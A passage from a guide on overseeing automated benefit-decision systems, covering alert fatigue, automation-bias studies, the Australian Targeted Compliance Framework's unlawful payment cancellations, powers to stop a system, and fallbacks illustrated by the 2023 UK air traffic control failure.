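The documents also limit the number of alarms for each operator. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from a chemical engineers' safety body, collects the limits:

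| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| New alarms per operator in steady running | About 1 every 10 minutes | More than 2 every 10 minutes |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an "alarm flood" (more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes) | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

The first limit is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess a problem, act and see the effect. High-priority alarms should make up only about 5% of the total, with 15% medium and 80% low, so that the urgent ones stand out.

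The evidence for these numbers is weaker than their wide use suggests. VanCamp writes in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees and need more research. He sat on the ISA-18.2 committee and sells alarm software. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that other industries should adjust the targets to their own situation.

The agency's 248 flags come to about five every ten minutes over an eight-hour day, far too many for a single case officer. Suppose the agency divides them among 20 officers, who can each review 15 claims a day. Each officer then gets about 12 flags a day, or one every 40 minutes, which is within that limit. Every flag also has a defined response, since the officer has to open the claim and decide it.

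So the agency would pass, but more than nine of each officer's 12 flags would be false. About once a month, an officer would go a whole day without seeing a real error. Limiting the alarm rate protects staff from fatigue but does little about the cry-wolf effect, so the agency needs to track both the number of flags and the share that are right.

VanCamp also recommends that one abnormal event produce one alarm. If an employer changes its payslips and the software flags 60 claims as a result, the agency should hold all 60 and send one alert to the system owner, instead of having 20 officers each discover the same problem.

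### Automation bias

Automation bias, or relying too much on the system, can keep an officer who reads the alert from judging the claim independently. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a refusal because the screen wrongly shows "900 a week", and an error of omission by approving any claim that isn't flagged.

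An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, measured errors of commission. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

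Training in AI doesn't remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to look at suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were given error-free suggestions and scored 84.9% on average. The other half were given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3% on average. About 70% of the physicians in each group looked at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

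Experience helps people resist AI errors in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. False AI findings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers didn't change their ratings. However, each of these groups had only 30 readings, and the mammography experiment shows that experience doesn't always protect people.

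People are more likely to accept wrong advice when it comes with apparent evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the answer and could then change their own. When physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did.

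For the agency, this means a link to the payslip beside a refusal may do harm as well as good. The mistake is in the pay period, so if the payslip does show "900", an officer who clicks the link sees support for the wrong answer.

### Warnings and displayed confidence

A flag warns staff that the output may be wrong, so the agency needs to know whether such warnings help people spot errors. The most encouraging result is from the 2026 paper *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 AI-trained physicians each diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was an average from three language models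 of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true effect could be small. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may recognise these more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all the models misread the payslip in the same way, the light would stay green.

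General warnings have done worse. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was unsure about, and answers that only hinted at the conclusion. Each made people rely less on wrong advice in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice as well as rejecting wrong advice. Some participants also became more confident after a bad decision. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust in AI answers, and one participant trusted the AI more because they took the disclaimer as a sign that it knew its limits.

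Showing people how confident the software is can also fail to help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the software. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

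People can learn how to interpret an AI's stated confidence if they find out quickly when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge 50 times whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the result each time. When the AI was overconfident, participants judged 55% of its answers correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants never learned to use its stated confidence.

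Dana Reid, an officer at the agency, rarely hears whether a claim she released was right, so she can't learn whether claims marked "10% chance of error" are wrong 10% of the time or 25%. A specific conflict, such as a recorded income four times last month's, is more useful to her than the percentage because she can check it against a document.

### Time and authority

The flags and the weekly audit take up 288 of the agency's 300 daily reviews. If two of the 20 officers are ill, capacity falls to 270, and the others have to rush or skip 18 claims. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) suggests how rushing may affect reviews. Medical experts used AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement, and in 29, right advice corrected a wrong one. Under time pressure, the rate of abandoned judgements stayed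 at about 7%, but the estimates were less accurate. The study gives only descriptive figures on the effects of time pressure, so it is weak support for any rule, but the agency has no reason to expect rushed reviews to be as good as careful ones.

Time also affects skill, since officers who rarely decide claims from scratch get worse at it. Section 7 takes up that problem.

The formal authority that the EU AI Act requires for overseers may not be enough. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that recommends decisions to caseworkers. A public register of algorithms describes the caseworker as having the final say. A member of a civil society organisation pointed out that the register couldn't show the conditions of the work. Caseworkers might be short of time, and might have to justify each departure from the recommendation in a report that quality-assurance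 staff check. This is one person's account of likely pressures, not an observation of caseworkers. But if disagreeing takes 20 minutes of writing and agreeing takes one click, a busy caseworker has a clear incentive to agree in doubtful cases.

The agency can remove the imbalance by asking for a reason of the same length whether the officer accepts or overturns an output. It should also make sure managers don't hold the number of overturned outputs against anyone.

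### When human review is still worth having

Studies of human review can mislead because many compare people who have AI advice with people who don't. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. That is good evidence for giving people the software, but to defend human review, the agency needs evidence that people with the software do better than the software alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which physicians worked with language models, and none showed that the combination automatically beat the model alone.

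The best evidence for human judgement comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases, in which some workers saw an algorithm's risk estimates while deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, but didn't follow the algorithm mechanically. Simulations in the paper suggest that workers and the algorithm together would be more efficient and fairer than the algorithm alone.

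*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also offers some reassurance from medical practice. It reports a trial in which a chatbot helped prepare patients' consultations. A statistical classifier couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who didn't, so there was no sign of copying. But the trial didn't deliberately give doctors wrong advice, so it is a weaker test of automation bias than the experiments above.

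For the example agency, the question is how many flagged errors officers can miss before the reviews stop paying for themselves. At the earlier prices of 10 units a review and 200 an error, and leaving aside correct outputs that officers wrongly overturn, the daily figures are:

| Share of flagged errors that officers miss | Wrong outputs that take effect | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 8,400 |
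| 20% | 35 | 9,520 |
| 35% | 44 | 11,200 |
| 65% | 60 | 14,560 |
| 78% | 68 | 16,000 |
| No review at all | 80 | 16,000 |

The 10% row matches HSE's *Control systems*, which assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to respond correctly one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. The 35% row matches a study by Chanda and colleagues, in which physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. The 65% row is the rate at which they did so when a source seemed to support the model's error.

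Review is therefore worth its cost even if officers are quite bad at it. But most claimants wouldn't call a safeguard adequate when it lets 44 or 60 wrong decisions through each day, and the agency shouldn't either.

### Remedies and how well they work

**Fewer alerts.** The review of drug alerts describes a large academic medical centre whose doctors got an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted more of them. ABB reports that a gas plant in Egypt went from 400 alarms every ten minutes to 8, and from 25 shutdowns a year to 6. ABB ran that project and sells others like it, and neither example had a control group. Cutting alerts can also remove important ones. Dunn and Sands mention a well-known contractor that "rationalized critical alarms out of existence". Before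 dropping a trigger, the agency should check on past claims how many errors only that trigger caught.

**Graded alerts.** *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital with three grades of alert intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts, interrupting people but rarely leading to an interception. More serious problems got higher grades, so the grade itself explains only part of the difference.

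If the agency copied the 80/15/5 split, about 199 of its flags would be low priority. If 15% of those were wrong and officers treated them as the hospital's doctors treated reminders, nearly 30 wrong outputs a day would go through. The agency should therefore use the grade to set the order in which officers open claims, but still require an officer to decide every one.

The agency could ask officers to record their own judgement before they see the system's advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites older experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide first. But in the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians all recorded an answer first and still gave up some correct ones. They could switch without explaining why, whereas the agency's procedure for refusals requires written reasons. The agency would have to measure whether requiring reasons is enough to stop officers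 from giving up correct judgements.

**Planted test errors.** Both ChatGPT trials used planted errors to measure how well physicians resist wrong advice, but neither tested whether planting them makes staff more careful. Planted errors would be useful to the agency mainly for measuring how often officers miss wrong outputs. It could add five invented claims with wrong outputs to the flags each day, using 5 of its 12 spare reviews, and would have 100 results after 20 working days. If officers missed 20, the true miss rate would probably be between 12% and 28%.

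The invented claims must never be able to produce a letter or a payment, and officers should know that the agency uses them. The agency can tell an officer the right answer immediately, which gives staff the kind of feedback that helped participants in Li and Steyvers's study. Planting errors won't fix the cry-wolf effect, though, because five a day would raise the share of correct flags only from 23% to 24%, and reaching half would take 136 a day.

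## Deciding to stop the system

Reviewers can catch some of a system's usual mistakes, but they can't do much about a sudden rise in high-confidence ones, because the system doesn't flag them. To protect the affected claimants, the agency has to stop some or all of the system's decisions. Someone must decide how much to stop and have the authority to stop it in time.

### Degrees of stop

Suppose the agency's software refuses 400 of its 2,000 daily claims and serves ten regions of equal size. The agency could stop any of the following:

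| What stops | Claims a day that need a person | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, such as refusals on incomes between 400 and 450 | 30 | Staff know which rule is wrong |
| One type of case, such as foreign pensions | 100 | The errors share a feature, but nobody has found the cause |
| One region | 200 | A regional office's scanner or data feed is faulty |
| All refusals | 400 | Wrong refusals are rising and nobody knows why |
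| Everything | 2,000 | Nobody can tell which outputs are wrong |

Officers can handle 300 claims a day, so they could cope with any of the first three options if they put off other reviews. Stopping all refusals would leave 100 claims a day waiting, and stopping everything would leave 1,700.

Stopping refusals works differently from the other stops, because nobody knows whether the software will refuse a claim until it has processed it. The software therefore keeps running and issuing grants, including any wrong ones, but holds every refusal until an officer decides the claim.

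The harm from stopping a system also depends on what people already have. If an agency stops cancelling existing payments, recipients keep their money, but if it stops deciding new claims, applicants get no payment until staff handle their claims.

### A changed law and unchanged software

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the case mentioned in Section 1, a system kept stopping people's payments for over two years after the law changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how this happened.

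Since July 2018, the framework has penalised job seekers who miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or otherwise break the conditions of their benefit. Each failure without a valid reason earns a demerit. After five demerits, a person enters the "Penalty Zone" if officials judge them capable of meeting the conditions. The first failure in this zone costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, so the person loses four weeks' money and has to apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. Officers at Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse.

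Until 8 April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if there was no reasonable excuse. An amendment then changed "must" to "may". From then on, an officer who rejected an excuse also had to consider whether a cancellation suited the person's circumstances. It might not if, for instance, the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

The software stayed the same and cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, so nobody took the second step. A person was involved in every case, but the system never prompted them to consider the new question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with about 16% of the people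 using the employment service.

DEWR staff had believed the amendment would only give existing practice a firmer legal basis. The policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021, Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a meeting "critically important". DEWR replied that no process would change, and the Ombudsman found no record of further concerns.

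The quality checks missed the error because they rested on the same belief. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, and the Ombudsman found no assurance that the tests compared the software with the law. DEWR's other reviews looked mostly at how people made individual decisions. Services Australia checked whether the law supported its decisions, but its staff thought the law supported automatic cancellation, so even careful checkers were unlikely to object.

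Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the change, while they were advising DEWR on something else. The rest took much longer than it should have:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The lawyers raise the problem |
| Almost six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for advice on it |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses cancellations for persistent failures |
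| September 2024 | The lawyers finish their advice |

The Ombudsman called the delay of almost ten months unacceptable. He left open whether DEWR should have paused cancellations in September 2023, but concluded that it knew enough to act in March 2024. In his view, DEWR chose to "pass the risk of the consequences for cancellation decisions to job seekers". DEWR paused the cancellations two months before it had the final advice, so it was still uncertain when it acted.

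The 985 cancellations averaged about 1.2 a day. If they were spread evenly, about 350 came after the lawyers' first warning and roughly 110 to 150 after the draft advice.

### A pause that was too narrow

The July pause covered only cancellations for persistent failures. Under a separate provision, the system also cancelled suspended payments if people didn't reconnect with their employment service within four weeks. The system automatically cancelled 45 more people's payments under that provision after the July decision, and DEWR didn't pause these cancellations until 24 September 2024.

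The software also misapplied this second provision. It counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*, the fault dated from December 2020, and staff discovered it while changing the system. The number of people affected may be far larger than 45. The Ombudsman cites an analysis by the Guardian that put illegal cancellations at over 300,000, though he did not check that figure.

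The July pause also left out the one-week and two-week penalties. The 2022 amendment had changed "must" to "may" for these too, in the same subsection of the Act, but DEWR didn't pause them until 6 March 2025, eight months after it paused cancellations. It had paused penalties for people who lose a job through their own behaviour on 5 March. DEWR has identified 8,659 such instances since April 2022, involving 8,546 people, and says the decisions may not have been valid.

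The scope of a stop should therefore depend on the cause of the fault. When the example agency's system owner stops one rule, she should list every other rule that shares its legal wording, data or code. For each one, she can then either stop it or record why it is safe to leave running.

### What has happened since

The consultancy Deloitte examined the software for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), whose final report DEWR corrected and reissued in February 2026. According to the Ombudsman, the review had found by June 2025 that the software was increasingly unstable and that the review could give no assurance about the software's decisions. In a second report, in December 2025, the Ombudsman criticised how DEWR was compensating people (see Section 10). That month the government funded more human decision-makers. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*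 (2025), DEWR promised that these decision-makers would consider a person's circumstances, such as the risk of homelessness, before any reduction or cancellation.

In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Simon Duggan, who now heads DEWR, wrote that the framework would return in stages, with each provision resuming only once he was satisfied that the decisions and the software would comply with the law (Duggan, 2026). On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancellations for people who don't reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for people who refuse work. It expects the other provisions, including the one that led to the 985 unlawful cancellations, to resume in early 2027.

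Welfare groups opposed the restart and complained that DEWR had left important questions unanswered. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause, or about 220 a day. At that volume, a 1% error rate would wrongly cut off about two people a day, more than the 1.2 a day in the original failure. DEWR needs a very low error rate for a restart to do less harm than the fault that led to the pause, and it needs to keep measuring that rate afterwards.

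### What a power to stop needs

DEWR's secretary, the department's most senior official, made all of its decisions to pause. That may be right for a two-year pause, but the example agency sends its letters at 18:00 and may learn of a fault at 17:30. It needs a named person with the power to stop the system on every shift when the software makes decisions, including any at weekends. The system owner and two deputies could share the rota to cover illness and leave.

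The person on duty must be able to order any stop immediately, without asking anyone first. In Section 1, the senior official decided whether to stop everything, which only works if someone can reach that official in time. It would be better for the senior official to decide only whether to extend a full stop, which would otherwise lapse at the end of the next working day. If the alarm turns out to be false, the software can clear the waiting claims as soon as it restarts. The agency should also state in writing that it won't discipline anyone for a stop ordered in good faith. Otherwise, staff may do what Knight Capital's technicians did and look for the cause while the system keeps running.

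The power to stop a system also needs a clear legal basis. Natalie James, then DEWR's secretary, admitted to a Senate committee that she had doubts about whether some of the software was operating lawfully, but she declined to suspend the whole framework. InnovationAus' *Govt’s employment tech raises legal doubts* quotes her as saying, "I can't not administer" the Act. The Antipoverty Centre, in *Employment secretary admits to questionable legality of Centrelink payment penalties*, replied that the government had often paused the obligations before, including in 2022.

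Both sides have a point, but they were arguing about whether to suspend the rules, and an agency can also suspend only the software. The Ombudsman notes that under the Act the secretary "may" arrange for computer programs to make decisions, so in principle she could have had officers make them instead. With hundreds of decisions a day, though, there might not be enough officers. An agency should get legal advice on this before launch, so that the person on duty knows whether a stop is lawful.

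The stop also has to work. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it was applying its pause on cancellations manually. A manual pause depends on people remembering it, so a block at the point where letters and payments leave the agency is safer. Every few months, the example agency should test each degree of stop on invented claims, checking that the right outputs are held, the others still go out, and a restart doesn't release everything on hold. Without such tests, even a repair can cause harm. When DEWR fixed two earlier faults in the framework's software, the fixes created a third that wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

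Finally, the person who orders a stop should record when and why they ordered it, what it covers, what would justify a restart, and who needs to be told. The last item is easy to forget. When cancellations stopped in July 2024, DEWR made no public announcement, and it didn't brief the Ombudsman until late November. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning at least one job seeker that the next failure could lead to cancellation. DEWR's guidelines for employment services didn't mention the pause until June 2025.

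### Suspension under the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess entitlement to benefits, to monitor those systems according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the national authority that supervises such products, "without undue delay".

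If the deployer identifies a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

The standard of evidence is low, because the deployer needs only a reason to think there may be a risk. If similar rules had applied to the Australian framework, DEWR would have struggled to justify waiting for final legal advice, and the draft advice of March 2024 would almost certainly have met the standard. The duty to inform an outside body would also have brought in a regulator months before the Ombudsman heard of the problem.

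Article 26 gives little guidance on how to suspend a system, though. It refers to suspending use of "that system" and doesn't mention stopping a single rule or region. An agency that stops only part of its software should therefore record why the rest doesn't pose the same risk and send the explanation to the authority. The article also sets no conditions for restarting and doesn't cover people left waiting for a decision.

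### Stopping too late and stopping too early

The argument for stopping at the first serious doubt goes like this:

1. Every day that a faulty system runs, it adds wrong decisions, and some of the harm is permanent.
2. A stop only delays decisions, and people recover from a delay more easily than from a wrong decision.
3. The people who would order the stop have reasons to put it off, such as backlogs and embarrassment.
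4. So when they are in doubt, they should stop the system.

The Australian case supports the first premise and is consistent with the third. The second premise is weaker, because whether it holds depends on the kind of decision. Delaying a cancellation does not harm the job seeker. But a new claimant with no income can lose their home while waiting for approval, just as they could after a wrong refusal. If a hospital stops the software that ranks patients by risk and goes back to treating them in order of arrival, an urgent patient may wait behind someone who could have waited safely. Frequent false alarms also do harm, because staff whose earlier stops caused needless backlogs will hesitate to stop the system again.

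The conclusion therefore holds best for decisions that take something away from people. For these, the agency can work out how much doubt is enough. Section 4 priced a wrong refusal at 400 units and a wrong payment at 100, and the same prices are reasonable for cancellations. If q is the chance that a cancellation is wrong, a pause is worthwhile when

400q > 100(1 − q), or q > 20%.

DEWR had to judge how likely it was that the lawyers were right. Even if they were, some of the payments might still have been cancelled after a proper decision. By December 2025 DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, or about two-thirds. If that share is right, a pause was worthwhile once there was about a 30% chance that the cancellations were unlawful (30% × two-thirds = 20%). DEWR could reasonably have put the chance that high in September 2023, and by March 2024, in the Ombudsman's words,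 the risk had "assumed a high level of certainty".

### Comparing harm per day

For new claims, the agency has to compare the harm on both sides:

- **Harm per day of running** = extra wrong decisions a day × harm of one wrong decision
- **Harm per day of stopping** = claims waiting × share of claimants who qualify × harm of a day's wait

Suppose the error rate doubles to 8% and nobody knows why. The software makes 80 extra wrong decisions a day, at an average cost of 200 units each, so leaving it running costs 16,000 a day. During a full stop, 1,700 more claims join the queue each day. If 80% of claimants qualify and each day's wait costs them 5 units each, the first day costs 6,800. The second costs 13,600, because 3,400 people are now waiting, and the daily cost keeps growing.

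| Length of full stop | Harm avoided | Harm from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16,000 | 6,800 |
| 2 days | 32,000 | 20,400 |
| 3 days | 48,000 | 40,800 |
| 4 days | 64,000 | 68,000 |
| 5 days | 80,000 | 102,000 |

A full stop is therefore worthwhile if staff expect to fix the fault within three days. If the error rate had tripled to 12%, the limit would be eight days. This calculation assumes that the repaired software clears the queue immediately, and it leaves out the cost of officers skipping reviews to decide claims by hand.

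The alarm could also be false. A one-day stop costs 6,800 and saves 16,000 if the fault is real, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above about 43%. A single week at the warning level in Section 3 might not justify a stop, but a week at the stop level easily would.

Now suppose the system owner learns that all the extra errors are wrong refusals. Running the software then costs 32,000 a day (80 × 400), and she can stop only the refusals. The software would refuse 480 people a day, and officers can decide 300 of those claims, which leaves 180 people waiting. If a quarter of them qualify, the first day's wait costs about 225 units. Officers would have no time to review flagged grants, so up to 56 more wrong grants would get through each day, at a cost of up to 5,600. The total cost is under 6,000 on the first day and under 70,000 over ten days, compared with 320,000 if the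 software keeps running. This stop is worth ordering even if the chance of a real fault is only about one in five.

Whether a full stop is justified depends heavily on how much harm a day's wait does. If the average claimant has no other money and each day's wait does 20 units of harm instead of 5, the first day of a full stop does 27,200 units of harm, which is more than it prevents. The first day of a refusals-only stop would still do only 900. The person on duty at 17:30 has no time for this arithmetic, so the agency should do it in advance and give them a one-page table of faults, stops and time limits.

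## Fallback procedures and the staff they need

The person on duty can use the one-page table to decide what to switch off. They also need to know what happens to the claims, because 2,000 arrive every day whether or not the software is running.

### Five ways to handle cases without the system

An organisation has five basic fallbacks and can combine them:

| Fallback | What happens | When it fits | Main weakness |
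|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Engineers bring back the software that ran before the last change | A recent update caused the fault | It may lack newer rules |
| Simpler rule | A short fixed rule decides the plain cases | A few reliable facts settle most cases | It gets unusual cases wrong |
| Manual decision | Officers decide from the documents | Cases are few, or a lot is at stake in each | It is slow |
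| Provisional decision in the person's favour | The agency pays now and decides later | Most people qualify, and delay hurts them | Some people get money they may have to repay |
| Waiting | Cases queue until the system returns | The outage is short, and delay does little harm | Someone has to clear the queue |

Some organisations can also switch to another supplier's model, which Section 9 covers.

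Restoring the previous version is the quickest remedy when last night's update caused the fault. It doesn't help when the cause is a change in documents or rules that the software doesn't account for. Every earlier version would misread the redesigned payslip from Section 1, and June's version would apply June's income limit in July.

A simpler rule can work without the faulty part of the system. If the payslip reader has failed, the agency could grant any claim where the tax record shows an income below 300 a week, well under the limit of 400, and have officers decide the rest. Since this rule never refuses anyone, its only errors are overpayments.

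### Letting cases through or blocking them

A system "fails open" if it lets cases through when it breaks down, and "fails closed" if it blocks them. The right choice depends on whether wrongly letting cases through or wrongly blocking them does more harm, and on how long the breakdown lasts.

Suppose 1,200 of the example agency's 2,000 daily claims are renewals from people it paid last month, and 95% of them still qualify. The agency can fail open by paying last month's amount again. If a wrong payment counts as a loss of 100 units, the average loss is 5 units a claim. Failing closed makes these people wait, and if each day of delay counts as a loss of 5 units for a claimant who qualifies, the average loss is 4.75 units a claim per day. Failing open therefore results in a smaller loss once the outage lasts more than about a day. Over three days, the loss is 18,000 units if the agency pays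 all 3,600 renewals and 34,200 if it makes these people wait.

If 80% of all claimants qualify, only 57.5% of the 800 daily first-time claimants do. Paying all first-time claimants would cost 42.5 units a claim, and making them wait costs about 2.9 units a day, so failing closed is cheaper for roughly the first two weeks. The agency should therefore pay renewals automatically during an outage and assign its officers to first-time claims. It needs the legal power to do this, and it must tell claimants in the letter that the payment is provisional. It should also decide beforehand when it will ask for money back, because collecting debts from people on low incomes harms them too.

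Unlike a benefit system, a border check should usually fail closed. Suppose software compares travellers with a list of dangerous people, and one traveller in 50,000 is on it. If the software fails and officials close the gates, each traveller waits an hour, which counts as 1 unit of harm. If they open the gates, one dangerous person gets in for every 50,000 travellers. Closing is better if admitting that person would do more than 50,000 units of harm, the equivalent of 125 wrong refusals of benefit. Officials can recover at least some overpaid benefits, but they may never find a dangerous person they have let in. Failing open also gives a dangerous person a reason to cause the failure.

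The gates can't stay closed for long, because planes keep landing. If each traveller waits eight hours, the break-even harm rises to 400,000 units. A better fallback is for officers to check passports by hand against a recent copy of the list, stored on computers that work without the main system.

### Three tests for a fallback

Before an agency relies on a fallback, it should ask three questions:

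- **Does the fallback share the fault?** It might use the same software, data feed, network or misreading of the law.
- **Can it carry the load?** The agency should compare cases per day with what the fallback can handle, including the staff who would have to run it.
- **Is its error less harmful?** The comparison is with leaving the system running and with making people wait.

In the payslip case, officers who read the documents themselves don't share the fault and get only 1% of claims wrong, but they can decide just 15% of the claims. The agency can still use them for that 15% and choose another fallback for the rest. A fallback that shares the fault is much less useful because it fails when the agency needs it.

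### The UK air traffic control failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control shut itself down, and so did its backup. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how it happened. NATS (En Route), or NERL, is the company that controls flights over the UK.

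The trigger was a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named places along the route, and the European body Eurocontrol adds more of them before it passes the plan on. NERL's software looks for the points where the aircraft enters and leaves UK airspace. It accepted an exit point only if the airline's original plan included it, so it rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan included a DVL, but this was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it.

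The software treated this as a critical error and failed closed, disconnecting itself so that no corrupt data could reach the controllers. The backup then took over, processed the same plan and disconnected itself too. All of this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which could protect NERL against a broken machine or cable. But it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so a coding error would affect both systems.

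Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. They had seven terminals, which they normally used only to correct the few plans that the software rejected. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 that the software processed in a typical busy hour. A second control centre also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter full plans. The system held four hours of processed data, which gave NERL some time. Staff used most of their capacity to update flights already in the air.

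| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems shut down |
| 09:06 | An engineer contacts the on-call specialist, who is at home |
| 11:00 | Limits on flights begin, at 360 an hour for all UK airspace and later 60 and 30 |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 12:39 | Engineers hold a call with the software's manufacturer |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last limits end |

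Restarting the software didn't help, because another system kept sending it the same flight plan. NERL followed its procedure for passing problems up from one level of engineer to the next, so it didn't ask the manufacturer for help for more than four hours. The manufacturer's engineers estimate that they found the solution within half an hour of joining. The outage lasted almost six hours and the flight limits ended after nine and a half hours, but some passengers didn't complete their journeys until the following weekend. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

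Manual entry served its main purpose, since the review found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure, but it couldn't handle the workload. NERL estimated that manual entry at 80% of the software's capacity would take about 200 more staff in the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year, and would produce more errors. The review panel agreed that this wasn't justified. The decision is closer on cost alone, because the failure cost as much as seven to nine years of those salaries, and an earlier major NERL outage had happened almost nine years before, in December 2014. But extra staff would have prevented only part of the cost of the failure, and NERL's objection about errors would remain.

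The panel thought the system should have set the problem plan aside. NERL had argued that stopping was safest because the software couldn't tell whether one plan was bad or many. In June 2024, NERL found that the original 2018 version of the software would have sent this plan to staff and carried on with the others. The manufacturer had left out the check that allowed this when it rewrote the software in 2021 to support a change in the airspace. NERL hadn't known the check existed. Engineers probably couldn't have brought the earlier version back quickly, because it predated the airspace change.

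An agency can answer NERL's argument by counting the claims that its software can't process. The example agency's software could send each of these claims to an officer and continue, but stop if there were more than 20 in an hour. One strange payslip would then affect only one claimant, and a fault that affected many claims would still stop the system.

### Clearing the backlog

In a three-day outage, the example agency's officers decide 300 of the 2,000 claims that arrive each day. The other 1,700 join the queue, so 5,100 are waiting when the software restarts. (This assumes the agency makes no provisional payments.)

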